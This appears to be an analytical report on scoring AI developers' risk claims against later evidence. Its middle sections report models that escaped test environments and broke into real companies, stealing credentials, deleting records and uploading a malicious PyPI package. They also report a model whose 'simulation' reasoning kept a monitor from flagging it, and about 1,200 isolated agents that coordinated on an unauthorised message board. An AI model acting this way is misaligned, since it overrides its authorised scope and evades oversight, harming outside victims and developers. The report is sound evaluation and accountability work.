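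A better objection is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, but still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. AISI disclosed that during its own tests in July, agents running on other models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

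Later tests have not contradicted OpenAI's narrower claims. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its own coding tasks and recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI's results do not bear on that count. In the same simulation, however, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

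The general claim about staying within scope is weakened. A scorer would have to call it contradicted if they had decided in advance that it would fail if Astra left its scope more often than Sol in any comparable test. But OpenAI set no such condition and presented the claim as a finding from its own tests. "Weakened" seems fairer to me only when the claim is read as a report of those tests. A customer who read it as a promise about new situations would have been misled.

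On 9 September, before AISI published, OpenAI added a caveat to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Socket's account of the system card also covers AISI's test, which suggests that OpenAI disclosed the awkward result there. The shorter overview does not mention it.

### Warnings that later tests could check

Later tests can also support a developer's warning. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and by the time it released the model, it had firmly concluded that Astra did. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a web browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system. The "Critical" finding means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected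 systems without a person guiding each step.

AISI tested something close to this on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

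The test was easier than AISI intended because a setup error gave the models access to internal systems at the start, although they had no login details. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A test on one small network can't establish what Astra could do across "many" systems. Still, repeated failure would have counted against OpenAI's finding, so it is upheld for now.

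AISI's own forecast was less accurate. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Outside testers can underestimate models too, so their forecasts should also have claim records.

The evidence on biology supports the warnings less well. By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much models from that period helped beginners in a physical laboratory.

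Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. To guard against bias, they registered the study in advance, fixed the statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and used independent judges. On the main measure, 5.2% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% without it, or about four people compared with five in groups of nearly equal size.

The result suggests that the companies may have been overcautious, but it tests their designations only in part:

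- No later trial can contradict a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability.
- The numbers are tiny. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial is compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chances or cutting them by four-fifths.
- People in the trial's comparison group could use the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold takes the tools of 2021 as its baseline.
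- The trial concerned laboratory skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The designations concern weapons, which also require planning and acquiring materials.

In Anthropic's earlier planning trial, people with Opus 4 did far better than those without it. Perhaps AI was much better at improving a written plan than at helping a beginner carry one out. Hong and colleagues ran their trial partly because written benchmarks do not capture hands-on skill. Their result is good evidence against assuming that a high benchmark score leads to success in the laboratory, but weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026. The 2025 designations have not yet been scored for accuracy.

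### When the tester has something to sell

In October 2026 a security vendor claimed to have refuted a published figure of "0% attack success". The vendor benefits if other companies' protection looks weak, and no independent tester had replicated its result. The claim is still worth considering because security vendors are often good at finding flaws, but a scorer should not yet count it as an exception.

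The scorer first has to establish what the 0% meant. If it was the result of one set of attacks, the later success of a different attack does not make it false. Zero successes in 300 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The vendor's result could contradict the developer only if the developer had used the figure to claim that attacks in general would fail.

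When a vendor's test challenges a developer's claim, the record should state the vendor's commercial interest, which model version and safeguards it tested, and whether it shared its evidence. The existing verdict should stand, with the challenge noted beside it, until someone without a stake reproduces the result or the developer confirms it. The developer's confirmation would be enough because the developer would be admitting something against its own interest.

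Favourable evidence should also be labelled with its source's possible conflicts of interest. OpenAI published Gray Swan's figures in its own system card, and a testing company that hopes to keep working with a developer has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan shaded its results, but the weight given to them should still depend partly on whether a tester OpenAI did not choose can reproduce them.

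## Where have incidents and reviews contradicted developers' risk ratings?

Outsiders can attack a safeguard or repeat a capability test, but they have no direct way to test a risk rating such as "very low". Evidence about ratings comes mostly from incidents and from the developer's own records. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published a series of ratings and then disclosed failures that bear on them. The number of failures it has disclosed doesn't show that it judges risk worse than other companies do.

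### Four ratings of misalignment risk

In under a year, Anthropic has given four ratings of the risk that its models will cause serious harm on their own. The first, published by Bowman and colleagues on 28 October 2025, was "very low". Anthropic (2025) explained that this rating was already somewhat out of date because it relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, when the company finished the draft it sent to reviewers.

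In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating. It also disclosed that the model had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and, during internal trials, had aggressively acquired the tokens that give access to accounts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

The third rating came on 7 April and covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic used heavily internally but offered to only a few customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". While developing the model, the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but it warned that the same rigour would not be enough for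 more capable models.

On 14 August Anthropic rated the risk as "low", in a report that dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

These ratings cover different models and use different definitions of the threat. In the February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted harm from models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". In April it excluded "honest mistakes", and according to thezvi the August report excludes them too. In April Anthropic also left out routes to harm that depend on outside use, because so few customers had the model. The August rating therefore does not replace the earlier ones. Anthropic gave newer models a higher rating but did not say that it had been wrong about misalignment in February.

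### A rating raised for uncertainty

The Next Web reported that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, but maintained that its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the main disclosures came after that, on 21 and 30 July. Anthropic could have left them for its next report, so it deserves some credit for taking them into account.

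thezvi doubts that the arguments support "very low" at all. One of the report's eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, for example by someone who tampers with training data, is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total must be at least "low" as well. Anthropic could reply that it uses this claim only to justify confining the rest of its analysis to misalignment that arises by accident. In that case, its arguments support "very low" for accidental misalignment but not for the whole threat. thezvi himself leans towards "medium", though he thinks nobody has a strict definition of these words. Without one, a scorer can record that the rating rose by a step but not how much more likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe had become.

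Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to check whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to The Next Web. It reported no statement that it thought the authors knew to be false, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. But it judged one passage more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain research data out of training had failed repeatedly.

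Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, since it is one of the models that the section rates. Its criticisms are more credible than its praise because Anthropic accepted them as fair, and a company has little reason to concede a fault that does not exist. Anthropic published the section anyway and said that two of the criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

METR's outside review of the section followed on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they could not verify Anthropic's factual claims because they had no transcripts or logs. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

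### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's other change in August was to its February rating for chemical and biological weapons. This was a true correction because both ratings covered the same models and period.

A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap in the filters on the contractor platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting stopped the filters from blocking anything there or logging what they would have blocked, so nobody could have noticed the problem by reviewing the logs. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

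To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed in the 133 million exchanges. The Next Web gives the results:

| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers (*red-teaming*) | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a peaceful or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

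This is decent evidence against widespread misuse, but it could easily have missed a few bad actors. Sonnet 5 may have overlooked some harmful conversations, and nobody read the ones it did not flag. The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger weakness. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information, so the job would have been ideal cover for someone who wanted it. The Next Web mentions this same job in describing how an attacker could have been hired. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about 66% of the time. Even a reader who saw one of them might not have distinguished it from honest work.

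Anthropic thinks the gap did no harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. It changed the rating mainly because such an error makes other undiscovered errors more likely. That reason is sound, because the February assessment had overlooked the contractor platforms entirely.

Anthropic found another failure on the same platforms after an outside tip in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. The episode slightly weakens the April rating, since Anthropic had excluded outside use from that assessment, reasoning that access was limited.

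In September, Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current models (WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). This is a new judgment about the current models and does not correct the earlier one about the 2025 models.

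### Three breaches, then four

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

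All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The security company Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, stole credentials and reached a database of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
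- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

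Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic based this account on 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent helped select the runs and missed the batch in which a fourth break-in was later found. In that January attack, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

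The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring but does not prove the search was thorough, because a method that catches only 70% of break-ins would still catch four out of four about 24% of the time.

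None of the break-ins came close to the kind of harm the ratings concern. In April, Anthropic gave a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase in risk. A model breaking into a few companies doesn't by itself contradict a rating of "very low".

The break-ins weaken some of the support for the ratings. Anthropic listed isolated test environments among its safeguards in the April report, but at least some environments were open to the internet in January and again in April. The January incident also involved a version of the model that Anthropic rated in February, though it was an early one that Anthropic has not yet studied closely. thezvi objects that Anthropic relies on monitoring to notice a misbehaving model, but did not notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. However, Anthropic's April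 warning that its processes would not be rigorous enough for stronger models has held up well, since Mythos 5 then attacked real systems because nobody had checked a connection.

### Did the models think it was a simulation?

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were in a simulation and repeated this belief in their written reasoning. On that account, the attacks were more or less honest mistakes, which Anthropic's definition of the threat has excluded since April. Under the February definition, the attacks would have counted even if they were honest mistakes.

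Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on, and that the models were reckless in pursuing the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

The best evidence comes from *resampling*, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from partway through the recorded incident, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Clearer signs made it more likely to mention possible real-world harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding task were also much more likely to recognise that the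 system was real.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. The research model looked best in July because it stopped on its own, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original restraint may have been luck.

The July explanation was partly right. Mythos 5 stopped when researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins would have happened in properly isolated environments. The operational failure does not excuse the models' behaviour, though. The verdict is "withdrawn" because Anthropic replaced the explanation and had never specified what would prove it wrong.

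The research model's restraint had also given Anthropic some hope that more advanced models might respond better. Little of that evidence remains, but newer tests provide some support for the same conclusion. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In another set of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to break out of a restricted environment 59% of the time, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

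A harmful-action rate of 30% is still high, but its meaning is uncertain because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic had no warning of this from its earlier tests. Its system cards had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but the company had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

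### Which safeguards would have caught the attacks?

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in tests of hacking ability. In July the company claimed those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. It later tested this claim by running several of the safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
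|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyber misuse | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's check on risky actions | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Monitoring of internal use after the fact | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, but only because the model described the harm | About 50% of actions flagged |

The cyber filters end a session after one flagged turn, so they would have stopped all three attacks. They flagged the instructions before the models had done anything. The July claim therefore holds, although Anthropic ran the test itself.

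The third row matters more for the August rating. One claim behind that rating is that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in narrow conditions, "is likely to be mitigated". Anthropic's case relies partly on a monitor that reads records of the company's internal use and sends the worst examples to staff. This monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

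This weakens the August claim but doesn't contradict it. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, and has since added monitors that can block an action immediately and that reliably caught these attacks. But if the same argument can lead a model to attack and keep the monitor from flagging it, the model and the monitor are less independent as safeguards than they appear. The danger is greatest when a model really is trying to deceive its developer, which is the case the monitor is meant to catch.

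### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their supposedly isolated test environment, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August incident report.

METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

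To score OpenAI, one would need its exact words about containment or behaviour from before the attack. The same facts could produce very different verdicts:

- A claim that agents could not leave the test environment would be contradicted by the escape.
- A claim that the environment resisted known attacks would survive, because the agents used an unknown one.
- A claim that agents would not coordinate without permission would be contradicted by the message board.
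- A claim about how often a single agent breaks rules would need different evidence, since most of the agents' behaviour here depended on messages from others.

OpenAI was working on the assumption that the environment was isolated, and a false assumption counts as an exception only if the developer published it as a judgment. The breach should still count heavily in any assessment of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's later statements are easier to check. It described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's tests have weakened that claim. The Next Web also reported in August that OpenAI had disclosed that two more models escaped their tests.

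Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack to see whether its own models would carry it out. None of the eight production models it tested did. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding models for cheating during training makes such attacks more likely, but it can't establish what happened at OpenAI, because the simulated flaws were deliberately simple and the models came from a different company.

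### Google and Meta

Google's and Meta's ratings remain unscored. Anthropic said it disclosed the filter gap partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problem. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If a company has not searched its records, or has not published what it found, the lack of known failures is weak evidence that its judgments were right.

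The Basel rules treat missing evidence as an exception. Doing the same here would be unfair because no AI developer has an agreed duty to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. Any Google or Meta claim about containment or filter coverage should be marked "cannot be scored" until somebody checks it adequately.

### The cases so far

The delay in this table runs from the statement to the publication of the evidence.

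| Statement | Date | Later evidence | Found by | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misalignment risk "very low" for its mid-2025 models | October 2025 | None of the four break-ins involved these models | – | – | Cannot be scored |
| Anthropic: misalignment risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Break-in by an early version in January | Anthropic | About 7 months | Weakened |
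| Anthropic: chemical and biological risk "very low" | February 2026 | Filters off on contractor platforms | Anthropic | About 6 months | Withdrawn |
| Premise of that rating: filters covered all traffic | February 2026 | The same gap | Anthropic | About 6 months | Contradicted |
| Anthropic: misalignment risk "very low, but higher" for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Test environments open to the internet | Anthropic | Under 4 months | Weakened |
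| Anthropic: its standard of rigour would not suffice for stronger models | April 2026 | Break-in by Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Under 4 months | Upheld |
| Anthropic: break-ins were closer to an operational failure | July 2026 | Resampling experiments | Anthropic | About 6 weeks | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: released safeguards would have blocked the attacks | July 2026 | Filters tested on the transcripts | Anthropic | About 6 weeks | Upheld |
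| Anthropic: harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" | August 2026 | Monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack | Anthropic | About 4 weeks | Weakened |
| Anthropic: misalignment risk "low" | August 2026 | METR's investigation of the break-ins has yet to report | – | – | Cannot be scored |
| OpenAI: containment of its test agents | Before July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR | – | Not scored without a dated statement |
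| Google and Meta: containment and filter coverage | – | No published search comparable to Anthropic's | – | – | Cannot be scored |

The verdicts on the subject METR is examining may change. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff who may share confidential information.

Anthropic itself supplied the evidence for the table's one contradiction, both withdrawals and all three weakened claims, though outsiders prompted much of the search. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found the fourth break-in because METR needed the files.

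## How many contradicted judgments are too many?

Later evidence has contradicted one of the ten Anthropic statements scored so far. Whether that is a bad record depends on how many of the ten anyone could have refuted, and on how often even a careful developer would be wrong.

A bank's 99% VaR model should fail on 1% of days, but AI developers seldom state how often they expect to be wrong, so a scorer has to choose a tolerable error rate. At 5%, a developer with 20 tested claims would average one contradiction. The Basel Committee's rule for setting the zones also works for a sample of this size. The yellow zone starts at the first number of contradictions for which the chance of having that many or fewer reaches 95%. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 92.5% for two and 98.4% for three, so the yellow zone starts at three. The red zone starts at six, where the chance first reaches 99.99%.

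| Developer's true error rate | Green (0–2 of 20) | Yellow (3–5) | Red (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 67.7% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 59.8% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 38.1% | 58.4% |

A red result is strong evidence that a developer judges risk poorly. A green result is only weak evidence of good judgment, because a developer that is wrong 20% of the time, four times the tolerated rate, still has about a 21% chance of getting one. Starting the yellow zone at two contradictions would flag 93% of such developers, but also 26% of acceptable ones.

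Scoring more claims makes it much easier to detect a developer with a high error rate. With 10 claims, the yellow zone starts at two contradictions, and a developer with a 20% error rate stays in the green zone 38% of the time. With 50 claims, the yellow zone starts at five contradictions, and the same developer stays in the green zone only 2% of the time.

The zones also depend on the tolerated rate, and 5% is an arbitrary choice. If the scorer tolerates only 1%, the yellow zone for 20 claims starts at one contradiction and the red zone at three. A developer with three contradictions would be in the red zone at 1% but the yellow zone at 5%, so the scorer should announce the rate before counting.

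Counting a developer's claims is also harder than it looks. Two of Anthropic's ten statements cannot be scored, and one of the other eight was contradicted, which rates green. But five of those eight were only weakened or withdrawn. If the scorer leaves them out, Anthropic has one contradiction in three claims, which rates yellow. Neither colour means much, because these statements entered the record only when evidence about them turned up. To get a fair count, a scorer would have to list the claims when the developer publishes them and decide then how to treat withdrawals.

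### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers check ten claims and contradict none. If the claims are independent, a developer that is wrong with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^10 chance of such a record. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 25.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 26%. With twenty uncontradicted claims, the bound falls to 14%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 such claims, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At twenty tested claims a year, 299 would take about fifteen years, and by then the developer's models and methods would have changed many times.

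Statisticians often use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the bound at 3 divided by the number of trials. The rule is accurate for 300 claims, but for ten it gives 30%, which is somewhat too high.

The bound is a worst case and can mislead when used as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. Hers was the first positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With no false positives on record, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Using this bound as the rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A more realistic rate, based on what experts knew about the test, nearly tripled that chance to 5.3%, so the cautious assumption about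 the test had made the danger to the child look smaller.

A regulator could make the same mistake with a developer's warnings. If she assumes, to be safe, that a developer with ten uncontradicted claims is wrong 26% of the time, she will give too little weight to its announcement that a model has crossed a threshold.

Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the error rate that represents what people knew before they saw the record. A common choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the scorer had already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* claims. After *r* contradictions in *n* real claims, the estimated error rate is

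(a + r) / (a + b + n)

Take a prior of Beta(1, 9), equivalent to one error in ten earlier claims.

| Record | Raw error rate | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 7.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 66.7% | 23.1% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 3 of 10 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 of 100 | 20.0% | 19.1% |

The prior keeps a developer with three claims from looking either perfect or hopeless, and it hardly affects a developer with a hundred. For a developer with ten claims and no contradictions, it also lowers the upper bound on the contradiction rate from 26% to about 15%, but that drop comes entirely from the prior's ten imaginary claims and isn't evidence about the developer.

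Choosing a neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians regard as "noninformative". After ten trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. These priors also give half their weight to error rates above 50%, which are implausible for most events worth worrying about.

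The best prior would probably come from the pooled record of all developers on the same kind of claim, but nobody has assembled that record yet. Until then, a scorer could publish each estimate under a strict and a lenient prior, so that readers can see how much the choice matters. A prior can also make a new developer with a high error rate look better than it is at first. If a developer with a true error rate of 20% has two contradictions in its first ten claims, the prior above gives an estimate of only 15%.

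### Turning words into probabilities

A count treats all contradicted claims alike, however confident the developer was. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's August report called unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but described catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Being wrong about something "very unlikely" should count more against a developer than being wrong about something "somewhat likely", and a scorer needs numerical probabilities to weight the two errors.

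Developers are under little pressure to provide them. The European Union's code of practice accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative risk estimates, according to Ziosi and colleagues. One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is whether a framework states, at least partly in numbers, how much risk the developer will tolerate. One framework scored 10% on this criterion, and only because it expressed an intent to quantify risks.

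Other fields have official scales that assign a probability range to each phrase, but the scales differ. "Very unlikely" means under 10% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 5–20% in US intelligence reports. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales, including the European Food Safety Authority's, where "very likely" stops at 95%, and the IPCC's, where it extends to 100%. A developer that didn't define its terms could later cite whichever scale suited it.

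Readers disagree even more about what probability words mean. Members of the public took the IPCC's "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand medical risks. The European Commission's guidance for drug labels reserves "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01–0.1% of cases, but lay readers put it at 10% on average, with answers from 0 to 80%.

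*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether presentation could help by showing sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 people. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind, and the researchers measured how far each range overlapped with the official range.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range |
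|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| A link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Definitions that appear under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| The range in brackets after the words | 66% |

Fewer than half of the participants who could open definitions through a link or with the mouse pointer reported or showed any use of them, so a glossary at the back of a risk report would probably do little. Answers also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the kind of phrases AI developers mostly need, than for "likely" and "very likely", with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points compared with 13.

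The simplest solution is for developers to print a probability range beside each rating. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its ratings for eight years, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first because the numbers looked more scientific than they were, but they got used to the practice and paid more attention to their estimates. Existing scales would still be too coarse for catastrophes. Even the IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, and few people would call a 0.9% chance of catastrophe "very low". A scale for AI would need several steps below 1%.

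If a developer won't give numbers, a scorer can publish a table in advance that translates the developer's words into probability ranges, then calculate the score at both ends of each range. The table should reflect what the developer plausibly meant, so it would be absurd to score Anthropic as if "very unlikely" meant 41%, even if many readers take it that way. Readers' interpretations do matter when judging whether the report communicates well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes one definition under which a statement of confidence is calibrated if people can use it to make calibrated predictions of their own. An undefined "very low" would probably fail that test.

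A model's failure rate on a test may be a poor substitute for the probability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises benchmarks for often presenting such frequencies as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, usually without any margin of error. A model that misbehaves in 2% of test cases might do so far more or less often in use, depending on how closely the cases resemble what users ask.

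Some risk judgments can be checked even if they don't include a number. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a scorer can at least check whether later evidence supports the comparison with previous models.

### Scoring the stated probabilities

Once each claim has a probability, a *scoring rule* can compare it with the result. Let *p* be the stated chance that a claim will prove false, and let *o* be 1 if later evidence contradicts the claim and 0 if the claim is upheld. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between them:

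Brier = average of (p − o)²

The *logarithmic score* uses the probability that the developer gave to what actually happened:

Log = −average of ln(probability given to the actual result)

Lower is better for both. Suppose three developers each make ten claims, and later evidence contradicts one claim from each. The developers differ only in the risk of error they stated for every claim.

| Stated risk of error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
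|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.096 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.36 |

For the developer that stated 2%, each of the nine upheld claims adds 0.02², or 0.0004, and the contradicted one adds 0.98², or 0.9604. The total is 0.964, an average of 0.096 across the ten claims. The developer that stated 10% does best on both rules because one in ten of its claims failed.

Whether it is worse to be too confident or too cautious depends on the scoring rule. The developer that stated 2% has a better Brier score than the one that stated 20%, but a worse logarithmic score. The difference grows at the extremes. A developer that stated a 0.1% risk for each claim would have a Brier score of 0.100, about the same as the one that stated 20%, but its logarithmic score would be 0.69, by far the worst of the four. If it had stated a risk of zero, its logarithmic score would be infinite.

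The logarithmic score therefore seems better suited to reassurances about severe harm, where false confidence is the main worry. But a single contradicted claim can dominate a developer's record for years. A scorer could limit this by treating any stated risk below 0.1% as 0.1%, but would then score a stated risk of one in a million the same as one in a thousand.

Under both rules, a developer gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and states *q*, its expected Brier score is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* is 10%. But this holds only if someone will discover every error. If outsiders find 30% of errors and the scorer marks all other claims as upheld, the claim has only a 3% chance of being contradicted, so the developer gets its best expected score by understating the risk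 as 3%.

Luck affects these scores as much as it affects a simple count. A developer whose claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong will get through ten without a contradiction 35% of the time. When that happens, stating a 2% chance of error earns a better score than stating the correct 10%. With so few claims, small differences between developers' scores mean almost nothing.

### Unequal scrutiny

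Suppose two developers each publish 20 claims and get 20% of them wrong. Many researchers examine the first developer's claims, and they find 90% of its errors. Hardly anyone examines the second's, so only 30% of its errors are found. The first developer can expect 3.6 contradictions and the second 1.2. With the zones above, the first has a 73% chance of landing in yellow or worse, compared with 11% for the second, even though they are equally inaccurate.

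The number of contradicted judgments found can depend on chance. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught its models' break-ins. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident, the break-ins might have gone unnoticed and Anthropic's record might look cleaner.

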